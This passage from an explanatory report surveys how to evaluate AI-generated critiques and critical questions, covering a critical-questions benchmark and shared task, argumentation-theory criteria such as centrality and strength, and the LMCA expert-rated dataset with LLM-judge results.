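To test a model, the researchers have it write three questions for each of 34 test passages. For each new question, a program looks for a reference question that asks for the same information and gives the new question its label. One version of the program converts questions into vectors and accepts the closest reference if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.65. Other versions use a language model to judge whether any reference matches. The model's score is the percentage of its questions labeled "useful", and a question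 without a match counts as not useful.

The researchers needed references because language models applied the labels very poorly on their own. None of the three they tried, all from 2024, reached a kappa above 0.1 with human judgments. Matching new questions to references worked better, but at first about 35% of the questions matched none. The researchers then added 1,326 questions that people had labelled for a competition on the same test passages. After that, the vector method reached a kappa of 0.48 against human labels, and matching by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.41. The paper calls Claude the most reliable matcher, but that was true only before the questions were added.

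These are the percentages of useful questions for the 11 models, by matching method:

| Model | Vectors | Claude | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 50.3 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 53.3 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.3 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.9 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 57.7 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
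| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 47.8 | 48.7 | 57.6 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 47.7 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 44.9 | 36.2 | 44.3 | 41.8 |

Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, but the order at the top means little because each matching method ranks a different model first. Annotators considered 43% of the original reference questions for these passages useful, and the models' scores are not far above that. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current models would do.

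Half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for some claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also relied on stock questions, but it was better at choosing which claim to ask about, so more of its questions were useful. Choosing the right claim is part of engaging with an argument, but the benchmark gives no extra credit for also saying something specific about that claim.

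### Generating questions and selecting among them

The competition was a 2025 shared task in which 13 teams each submitted 102 questions for the 34 test passages. Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) scored the questions with the vector method and then labelled the unmatched ones by hand, as reported in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*. A team from ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain, won with 69 useful questions (67.6%).

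*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning system. GPT-4o wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, four with the passage's argumentation schemes described in the prompt and four without. GPT-4o then selected the best three, with instructions that if several candidates were redundant, the point they shared must be important.

The team had tested this design on smaller models, with Llama 3.1 writing the questions and Gemma 2 selecting them. About 58% of the selected questions were useful when the prompts left out the schemes, and about 57% when a single prompt described all of them. Mixing candidates from both kinds of prompt raised the figure to 62%. Another team found that schemes made its questions rigid and formulaic, and the least varied questions in the competition came from two of the four best systems, both of which used schemes.

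Selecting useful questions proved harder than generating them. Picking three of the eight candidates at random gave 55.9% useful questions. Gemma raised this only to 59.3%, whereas a perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. The last figure is an overestimate, because the perfect selector chose using the same automatic labels that determined the score, including any mistaken ones. Even so, the candidates usually seem to have included three useful questions. Gemma often failed to pick them, so a model that can list many objections may still be bad at recognizing which ones matter.

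ELLIS Alicante would have lost under automatic scoring alone, which gave it 50.0%, behind five other teams and one of the organizers' own baselines. The organizers then reviewed its questions that had matched no reference and found 18 of them useful. COGNAC, which led the automatic scoring, gained one question and went from 61.8% to 62.7%. It had given its model reference questions from similar passages as examples, which may be why its output matched the references so well.

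Hand-labelling identifies good questions that are missing from the references, but it has to be repeated for every new system. Adding the labelled questions to the references helps mainly with systems that ask questions similar to those from these 13 teams' systems, and a better model might depart from the references more often. *CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe et al., September 2026), a plan for a science-education project, still described the evaluation of generated critical questions as an open research problem.

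Systems in the shared task also made some basic misreadings. In one passage, the debate moderator Lester Holt questions Donald Trump and says that Trump had lied for years. The task was to challenge what Holt had said, but many systems instead asked Trump more questions like Holt's. In another passage, Hillary Clinton discusses a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing information. Reading the speaker correctly is necessary for a good question, but not sufficient. A team called Nompt designed its system to prevent such errors, and none of its questions about Holt's passages took his side, yet it finished last, with 38.2%.

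### Covering the list and finding the crux

Critical questions can also serve as a checklist. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, defines a coverage score as the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. An evaluator could similarly score a critique by counting how many of the applicable questions the critic raises.

The reading-app report's recommendation to buy the app is practical reasoning, for which Walton and Godden give five critical questions. Are there other means to the goal? Is the option acceptable, or the best one? Is it possible? Does it have bad side effects? Does it conflict with other goals? A reviewer could score five out of five by mentioning a cheaper app, a better use of the money, slow internet connections, screen time and the library budget, while the reviewer who pointed out the broken lottery would score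 zero, even though that objection is fatal.

The evaluator could add a second scheme for the inference from the test scores to the app's effect. Schemes for causal arguments include a question about whether other factors could have interfered, and the broken lottery is one example. But anyone can ask that question without opening the report. The reviewer found the table in the appendix and saw what it meant, which would count the same as the stock question in a coverage score.

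Coverage also depends on which scheme the evaluator thinks the argument fits. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine frontier models 200 moral dilemmas and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 identify the main scheme both in the reasoning before each verdict and in the justification offered afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two schemes differed on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Some of this may be noise in the classification, but a critic of the justification would still often have a different set of critical questions to ask than a critic of the reasoning, even though both support the same verdict.

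Henselmans and colleagues went further than the benchmark by having the models answer the questions. Claude adapted each scheme's critical questions to the dilemma, the model under test replied, and two judge models scored whether the replies were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The models generally defended themselves well, and when they failed, it was mostly because they gave insufficient support. The study tested the arguments, but the same procedure could test a critic's questions, because a question that the author can't answer adequately points to an actual weakness, not just a possible one. The score would then depend on who answers. A poor defender would make an ordinary question seem stronger than it is, and a glib one could satisfy lenient judges without adequately answering a good question.

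## Criteria for judging engagement, applied to an example

Critical questions are about the argument under review, but an annotator judging engagement also needs questions about the critique. The six questions below combine ideas from the theories described so far. None of the theorists proposed this list, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Target: which claim or inference does the critique attack? Inferences are included because of Pollock's undercutting defeaters, which leave every stated premise alone.
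2. Fidelity: does the text make that claim, or need it? This comes from the pragma-dialectical rules on standpoints and unstated premises.
3. Centrality: how much of the conclusion depends on the target? Walton's test of relevance and Johnson's idea of a crucial premise both lead to this question, and Dewar applies the same idea to plans.
4. Specificity: is the reason specific to this text? The closest theoretical idea is the bound challenge of van Laar and Krabbe.
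5. Prior answer: does the text already answer the objection? Johnson expects authors to deal with standard objections, and Johnstone held critics to a similar duty.
6. Strength: how far does the reason succeed against the target? In van Laar and Krabbe's analysis, a critic who names a consideration relies on two claims: that the consideration holds, and that it is a good reason against the target. The author can dispute either.

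Strength comes last because a critique can give a good reason against a claim the text didn't make. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a text arguing that AI agents are potentially very dangerous because they can remember everything. A critic describes an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such agents are always dangerous, but the text argued only that they could be. Cooper and colleagues would give the critique fairly high marks for strength and very low ones for centrality.

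### Scores for the six critiques

| Critique | Target | Fidelity | Centrality | Specificity | Already answered? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lottery | A lottery decided which classes got the app | Yes | High | High | No | High |
| Figure label | The unit on a chart's axis | Yes | None | High | No | Complete |
| Replacing teachers | An app can replace teachers | No | None | Low | Does not arise | High, against that claim |
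| More robust analysis | The evidence is sufficient | Yes | High | None | Impossible to tell | None |
| Comparison group | The district compared classes with and without the app | Yes | High | Low | Yes | None |
| Bad reason against the lottery | A lottery makes the comparison fair | Yes | High | Medium | Perhaps | None |

The broken-lottery reviewer found the evidence in the report's appendix, but a report doesn't answer an objection just by containing the evidence for it. The strength is high rather than complete because the district could still compare the classes as the lottery originally drew them. Cooper and colleagues lower the score somewhat when a minor, obvious change to the position would avoid the objection. That hardly applies here, since nobody knows what that new comparison would show.

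The reviewer who commented on the figure label would deserve a different score for asking which of the two units was right, because if the gain was 6 percent and not 6 points, one of the district's premises is wrong.

The request for more robust analysis scores well on centrality because its target, whether the evidence is sufficient, is so vague that everything depends on it. Cooper and colleagues penalize such critiques under strength, where a critic who says only that the position does not justify its claims generally gets zero.

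The comparison-group question matches the broken-lottery critique on fidelity and centrality, but the answer is already in the report. An annotator who reads only the critique can't know this, and such questions are common. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked reviews of 40 ICLR submissions and found answers in the papers to 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

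The bad reason against the lottery is the hardest to score. The reviewer doesn't deny that a lottery took place, so the objection must be to the inference from the lottery to a fair comparison, which the district needs. The reviewer's reason is true but doesn't count against that inference, because keeping the teachers' preferences out is what makes the comparison fair. If the district explains this in its report, it has also already answered the objection.

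One could instead say that the reviewer proves a different claim, that teachers had no say, and that nothing depends on it. The critique would then have full strength and no centrality. Cooper and colleagues met this ambiguity so often that they compare raters only on the product of the two scores, which is zero either way. The first description fits better because the reviewer says that the lottery undermines the result. So the critique is wrong but engages the argument, though not very specifically. The product hides a useful difference, because it is also zero for the figure-label reviewer, who was right about something trivial, whereas this reviewer found an important part of the argument and misunderstood it.

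### Finding the load-bearing claims

To check a score for centrality, an annotator can write out the argument, including its unstated assumptions, then delete one premise at a time and see how much support the conclusion still has. Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, developed a formal version of this test. Deleting a premise doesn't mean supposing that it is false. The annotator only stops using it as evidence, as one might with a claim that is too controversial to rely on. For the reading-app report, the deletions have these results:

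- Without the 6-point difference, the district has a lottery and a test but no result, so nothing supports the conclusion.
- Without the lottery, the difference is still evidence, but weak.
- Without the claim that the test measures comprehension, the district has evidence only that the app improves something.
- Without the assumption that 6 points are worth the price, the evidence that the app works is unaffected, but the recommendation to buy it no longer follows.

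Vorobej distinguishes three types of support: conclusive, partial and none. An argument is linked if deleting some premise leaves the conclusion with a weaker type. The district's argument is linked, since its conclusion has no support without the 6-point difference. But removing the lottery doesn't change the type of support, which is partial either way. Annotators therefore need a finer scale. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) describes a version by Robert Yanal, which tests whether the conclusion has much less support without the premise. The lottery clearly passes that test.

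Some premises, which logicians call convergent, support a conclusion independently of one another. In one of Vorobej's examples, someone infers that all queens are rich from 26 premises: Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on to Queen Zenobia. Deleting any one premise leaves 25, so each looks dispensable even though together they are the whole argument. If a critique attacks several premises, the annotator therefore has to delete them all together. Cooper and colleagues likewise judge the centrality of the attacked claims in combination. *Linked Argumentation* reports Walton's view that a critic can refute a linked argument by showing that one premise is false or inadmissible, but has to test convergent arguments separately.

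The queens example also shows how deleting a premise differs from denying it. A critic who says that nobody has checked Beatrix's accounts deletes a premise, but the other 25 queens still count as evidence. A critic who shows that Beatrix is poor denies the premise, and the conclusion is then false. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to treat "X may not be true" and "X is false" as attacks on the same point. This works for most premises, but a critic who shows that Beatrix is poor has also attacked the conclusion, so the annotator should record both targets.

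Yu and Zenker object that tests of this kind are circular. Theorists want to identify an argument's structure before they evaluate it, but the tests require a judgment about how well the premises support the conclusion. Vorobej had already answered a similar objection by arguing that evaluation has many stages, so an early judgment can guide later ones. That reply seems good enough for annotators, who need to know how much of an argument depends on a claim but don't need a label for its structure.

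A more practical difficulty is that the result depends on how one writes out the argument. Yu and Zenker discuss the inference that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. The two premises look independent until one writes out the assumption that a wet swimming suit means its owner has been swimming. The wet suit then seems to support the conclusion only in combination with that assumption. Annotators should therefore agree on one reconstruction, a step that Ryu and colleagues automated, before they score any critiques. They also can't test every combination of premises in a long text. Ten premises allow 10 single deletions and 45 pair deletions, so it makes sense to test only the combinations that critics attack.

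### Omissions, framing and unclear conclusions

A critic who complains of an omission can't point to a sentence, so the annotator can reverse the deletion test by adding the missing information and asking whether the conclusion would then have less support. Adding the extra half hour of reading would reduce the support, but adding a history of reading instruction would not. Sometimes the critic doesn't name any missing information, as in "but this policy could have other downsides". Cooper and colleagues give such a point no credit for strength. They call it "priced in" because anyone who favours a policy already knows that policies can have downsides.

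Unstated assumptions are easy to find, but most are poor targets. Dewar writes that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated and either unimportant or safe, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. In a plan for a romantic dinner at a restaurant, the assumption worth questioning may be that the guest likes seafood. To check fidelity, the annotator can ask whether the author could reject the assumption and keep the argument. If so, the text doesn't need the assumption. Even when the text does need it, the critic still has to give some reason to doubt it.

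Whether criticism of a text's framing matters depends on what the text concludes. Suppose a reviewer says the district should have asked how best to spend its reading budget, instead of whether one app works. Like the objection that a free app works just as well, this bears only on the recommendation to buy the app. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to read conclusions somewhat literally. In their example, a text says only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another. A critic who replies that the first system elects more extreme candidates gets zero for centrality, because the text never concluded that the first system was better overall. Literal reading protects authors from criticism of conclusions they didn't draw, but it also lets them avoid criticism of conclusions they only hint at.

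Other texts are ambiguous even when read literally. "The app improves comprehension" could be about this district's pupils or about children in general. A reviewer's objection that every pupil in the trial came from one district is central on the broad reading and irrelevant on the narrow one. Cooper and colleagues score mainly by the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so this reviewer would get a very low score if the two readings were equally plausible. Their rule prevents critics from choosing whichever reading is easier to refute, but it favours authors who write vaguely. Scoring each reading separately would avoid that but would take more work.

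### Best point, average point or worst premise

Suppose a reviewer makes ten points, of which the broken lottery scores 0.9 and the others score 0. The review gets 0.9 if its best point counts, 0.09 if the average counts, and 0 if the worst counts. Cooper and colleagues come close to using the best point. If 90% of a critique is wrong arguments and it contains one correct argument, they generally give it the same product of centrality and strength as the correct argument would get alone, unless the rest of the critique changes what that argument means. The wrong arguments lower a separate score for correctness and can lower the overall rating. Even a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 overall if it appears in an unclear critique full of errors.

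Whichever rule they use, annotators should answer the six questions for each point separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who gives a bad reason against the lottery and also corrects the figure label could get credit for the centrality of the first point and the strength of the second.

Scoring a critique only by its best point rewards quantity. If each of a model's objections independently has a 10% chance of being good, a critique with ten objections has a 65% chance of containing a good one, and a critique with fifty has a 99.5% chance. The expected average score is the same for both. A reader who picks a point at random can expect the average score, while only a reader who can recognize the best point benefits from it. The average may be the more realistic measure for people who rely on an AI critique because they can't find the flaws themselves.

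Scoring a critique only by its best point can also understate what it achieves. If the district had two independent studies and a reviewer refuted both, the conclusion would have no support left, even though either objection alone would have left it with some. Scoring the joint effect of all successful points is therefore better.

Within a single point, the worst premise matters more, because the critic's premises often depend on each other. Ryu and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the accuracy of criticisms that mixed true and false premises, because they weighed the premises differently. The researchers therefore had annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 and tried two ways of combining the scores. Under the worst-premise rule, a criticism fails if any premise scores 1 or 2. The other method averages the scores, giving more weight to less trivial premises.

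When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whole criticisms, its F1 against human labels was 0.137. When the researchers combined the model's and the humans' premise scores by the worst-premise rule, F1 was 0.466. Most of that improvement came from judging premises separately, since the model already reached 0.395 on individual premises. Some of the rest may be an artefact, because F1 tends to be higher when the target is more common. A criticism with several premises is more likely to contain a false one than any single premise is to be false. The weighted average made little difference to agreement, and slightly reduced it for three of the four models.

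The worst-premise rule is also harsh. The criticisms in the study had about four premises each. If an annotator wrongly rejects one true premise in twenty, a sound criticism with four premises will fail about 19% of the time. The rule also treats every premise as necessary. Suppose the broken-lottery reviewer writes that principals moved seven classes, when the table shows six. That premise is false, but the objection is as good as before. The annotator can use the deletion test here too, striking out the false premise and checking whether the rest still supports the objection.

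## Expert ratings of critiques of philosophical and policy arguments

Cooper and colleagues had experts score hundreds of critiques on criteria much like these six. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains short texts that argue for a position, critiques of those texts, and the experts' scores. The subjects include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and the risks of AI. The first release, described in a September 2025 paper, has 951 critiques, and an August 2026 version has 1,461.

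Cooper and colleagues wanted to test reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as whether utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, is the best moral theory. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree about some of the arguments. One critic might object that the theory fails when amounts of well-being are infinite. That is hard to dispute, but it hardly matters if the author only defended the theory for finite cases. Another critic might describe a case where the theory recommends something that seems clearly wrong. This objection is more central, but it depends on the reader sharing the intuition. The researchers expect judgments about individual critiques to be less contentious than judgments about the theory itself, especially when raters can see what the author has already said.

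### Positions, critiques and raters

The first release has 442 positions. The researchers adapted 168 from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework and 28 from other datasets, including transcripts of competitive debates. Models wrote most of the text for another 68, and the researchers wrote 27 by hand.

Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number, had their best LLM judges rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed on. They added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. A judge's error rate on LMCA is therefore probably higher than it would be on a random sample of model critiques.

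Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. A short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Except in some early ratings, the raters didn't see where a critique came from, although they could often tell when a model had written it. If two experts gave very different scores, they discussed the critique, and either could add a revised rating if they noticed something they had missed. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest LLM judges.

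### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what the critique is arguing |
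| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Raters give little credit for fluent writing. A dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity, because a reader who makes the effort can determine exactly what it means. A complaint that the author ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" counts as dead weight unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter. A bad argument doesn't count as dead weight, because it is at least an attempt to show that the position is wrong.

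Centrality and strength both measure proportional losses of credence, or degree of belief. The rater imagines a reader who finds the position compelling and hasn't thought of any objections. A centrality of 0.4 means that this reader would lose 40% of their credence in the position if the attacked claims turned out to be false. A strength of 0.4 means that the critique would remove 40% of their credence in those claims.

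The rubric illustrates centrality with a conclusion Z that rests on two independent claims, X and Y, each 50% likely to be true and each sufficient to establish Z. Refuting X lowers the probability of Z from 0.75 to 0.5, a loss of one third, so the centrality of X is 1/3.

Now suppose the critic only halves the probability of X, so that strength is 0.5. X then has a probability of 0.25, and Z has a probability of 1 − (0.75 × 0.5), or 0.625. Z has dropped by 0.125 from 0.75, a loss of one sixth, which equals the centrality of 1/3 multiplied by the strength of 1/2. The product therefore measures the damage to the position, whereas centrality measures only the damage that a completely successful critique would do.

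The multiplication is less straightforward when a critic attacks several claims. An attack on both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because Z has no support without them. If the critic halves the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.25, the probability of Z falls from 0.75 to 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or about 0.44, a loss of 42% rather than 50%. The product is meant to reflect how far the critique refutes the position, so a rater should put the strength at 0.42.

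If the position is an argument rather than a statement, the rater considers how much of the argument's effect on the reader the critique removes. The school district's trial raised the probability that the reading app works from 50% to 94%, and the extra-reading critique lowered it to 53%. The critique removed 41 of the 44 points the trial had added, so the product of centrality and strength would be about 0.93.

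### Straw men, generic complaints and bad additions

A critique that attacks a straw man gets a low centrality score even if it refutes the claim it attributes to the author. Raters score centrality by what the critic argues, so misdescribing the position doesn't lower the score if the critic argues against something the author does say.

A critic who calls a particular claim in a long text unjustified might score slightly higher for strength than one who makes this generic complaint about the whole text, because the author learns where to look. The score should still be low unless the claim is obviously suspect. Simple disagreement also scores poorly. If the author writes that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many", a critic who replies that 10% is a lot has to explain why it is a lot in that context.

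Adding a bad argument to a good one leaves the product of centrality and strength unchanged. Suppose a critic refutes X and adds an attack on Y that fails completely. Centrality rises from 1/3 to 1, because X and Y together are everything that supports Z. Strength falls from 1 to 1/3, because the critic has refuted only a third of what they attacked, so the product is still 1/3.

Appeals to authority get no credit for strength. If an author defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, a critique that says only that most philosophers reject dualism gets zero for strength. This rule is stricter than argumentation theory, where disagreement from other experts can defeat an argument. The rule makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it can make the score understate how much a critique should change a reader's mind.

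The rubric has no separate scores for fidelity, specificity or whether the author has already answered the objection. A critique that misreads the position usually scores lower on centrality, and one that is generic or ignores the author's answer usually scores lower on strength. A reader can therefore tell from the ratings that a critique does little damage to the argument, but not which of these problems it has.

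### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

Two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia show how close a bad critique can be to a good one. One critic objects to the first premise, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, because it contains an "ought". The other correctly objects to the second premise, that all of her beliefs are true.

Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the one about the first premise:

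| Score | First premise: experts | First premise: Claude Opus 4 | Second premise: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques have full centrality because the author's claim collapses if either premise is really an "ought" claim. The first critique has almost no strength because you can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and still deny that he ought to. The author had pointed out that this premise is only about what somebody believes, and the critic doesn't respond to that.

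Claude Opus 4's reasoning classified the first premise as "grammatically descriptive" but concluded that it "smuggles in normative content". The model never checked whether the premise could be true if Bertie had no such obligation. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. They found that getting models to reason more thoroughly, for instance by including examples in the prompt, prevented some of these failures but not all.

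The two critiques begin with nearly the same words and reach the same verdict on the argument. A program that measured their similarity to an expert's critique could easily give both high marks, as could a rater who judged only centrality.

### How closely the experts agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, which is 0 if the ratings are identical and grows as they move apart. For each critique, they take the absolute differences between the two raters' scores and add them up with these weights:

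loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the difference on that score. If the human rater scored clarity below 0.5, only the clarity and overall terms count, weighted equally, because a rater who doesn't understand a critique can't reliably judge its strength.

On the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and matched hers on everything else. Its loss was therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The expert who gave the critique 0.1 for strength and 0.05 overall had a loss of 0.045 against Cooper.

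Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 critiques. Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested in 2025. Two other experts, who rated about 100 critiques each, had losses of 0.159 and 0.151, and GPT-5's losses on the same critiques were 0.204 and 0.211. The experts' ratings were closer to each other than GPT-5's were to theirs, but the gap wasn't huge.

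The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

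The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5 had a loss of 0.169. Part of the drop occurred because each rater's own final scores were included in the average. But Cooper's loss had already fallen from 0.123 to 0.077 when she rechecked most of her ratings before seeing the other human raters' scores. She had the LLM judges' ratings, though the paper says these seemed to help much less than the rechecking itself. Many of the initial differences were therefore probably oversights rather than differences of opinion.

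This test also shows that errors in human ratings make models look worse. GPT-5's loss on these critiques was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings, but 0.169 against the final averages. Even a judge that reproduced the final averages exactly would have had a loss of 0.126 against her first ratings.

After the discussion, nearly all of the large disagreements had shrunk to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters, which is still a lot on a scale from 0 to 1. But in at least one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which is the kind of agreement Cooper and colleagues had hoped for. The evidence would be stronger if the raters had been less alike. Four of the six were authors of the paper, and the authors acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

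### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the hard-to-resolve disagreements arose because raters read the critique or the position differently. For example, one position was a blog post by Oesterheld about anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. The raters couldn't agree whether the post concluded only that anthropics still matters to people with a pragmatist outlook, or also that pragmatism is compelling. An attack on pragmatism is much more central under the second reading.

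Vague critiques caused a related problem. A critic sometimes hints at an objection that the rater knows to be good, and the rater has to decide whether the critic has made it. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models occasionally seem to make a correct point by accident and then show in the next sentences that they haven't understood it. An expert who fills in the missing argument credits the critique with engagement that the expert supplied. Experts may be more prone to this than other readers because they know more objections. The researchers suggest using positions for which a good critique has to spell out more.

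Raters also disagreed about how much an author already knows. One position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, and should relocate households if quotas fail. A critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. This objection is central, but anyone who proposes relocating households has presumably heard it. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

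Some critiques depend on an intuition. One author argues that poverty doesn't limit people's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. A critic compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it strange to say that only the first is free to walk. Three raters scored the strength of this critique between 0.70 and 0.83, and Cooper scored it 0.30. Of the 52 critiques in the test, this one and the one about relocation were among the three on which the raters still disagreed widely after the discussion.

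Other differences were easier to fix. Raters often misjudged what proportion of a critique was correct. They also found it harder to choose an exact score between about 0.2 and 0.8 than one near 0 or 1. Differences of less than 0.3 between two raters in that range sometimes had no concrete reason.

The experts had particular trouble separating centrality from strength, because critics rarely say exactly which claim they are attacking. For example, one position says that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, lets voters express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. A critic describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally and has to decide strategically whether to vote for both. Two of the four raters gave these scores:

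| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second rater | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The two raters agree almost exactly about how much the critic damaged the position, but for different reasons. Judging by their scores, Cooper thought the critic attacked something fairly important with moderate success, while the second rater thought the critic almost completely refuted something less important.

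LMCA is a limited measure of engagement. Centrality is the score closest to whether a critique addresses a point that matters, but the dataset's creators advise against using it alone. The product doesn't separate critics who missed the point from those who found it but argued badly.

### Models of 2025 as judges

Cooper and colleagues scored models with both the loss described above and a ranking error, which only compares critiques of the same position. If an expert gave two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that ranks them in the wrong order has an error of 0.02, and a model that ties them has an error of 0.01. Measured against Cooper's ratings, a model that preferred the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise to the critique of her second would have an error of 1.

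These are the results for some of the models, with lower numbers being better:

| Judge | Ranking error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
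| Random ratings | 0.173 | |

More capable models generally did better. GPT-5's ranking error was less than half that of random ratings, while GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, ranked no better than chance. The differences among the top few models were within the margin of error.

The two measures sometimes put models in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques better than GPT-5 nano but had a higher loss, probably because the loss also depends on how high a model's scores are in general. The experts' average overall score was only a little over 0.3, so a model that rates most critiques as decent will have a high loss even if it ranks them well. Calibration matters so much that only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a baseline that gave every critique the average score.

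Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

The ranking results also rest on less data than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 279 of the 442 positions had at least two rated critiques, and many had only bad ones. If every critique of a position is bad, a model's ranking depends on small differences that may be noise. The ranking error gives pairs of these critiques little weight, but they also provide little evidence about whether the model can recognize a good critique.

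### The version of August 2026

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of LMCA with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the dataset still mostly reflects one person's judgment.

The main score has also changed and is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A model therefore no longer loses points for rating every critique too highly. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Scores from this version can't be compared directly with the 2025 losses.

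LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent, makes up 20%, as does DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. An ideal model would score about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The highest index score on August 10, 2026 was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The index combines three tests, including LMCA, which measures how well models judge critiques. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach that total. The researchers report that the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA, and loosely estimate that models will start to approach it around August 2027. METR, an independent evaluator, has since included LMCA in its preliminary assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Claude Fable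 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that model's release.

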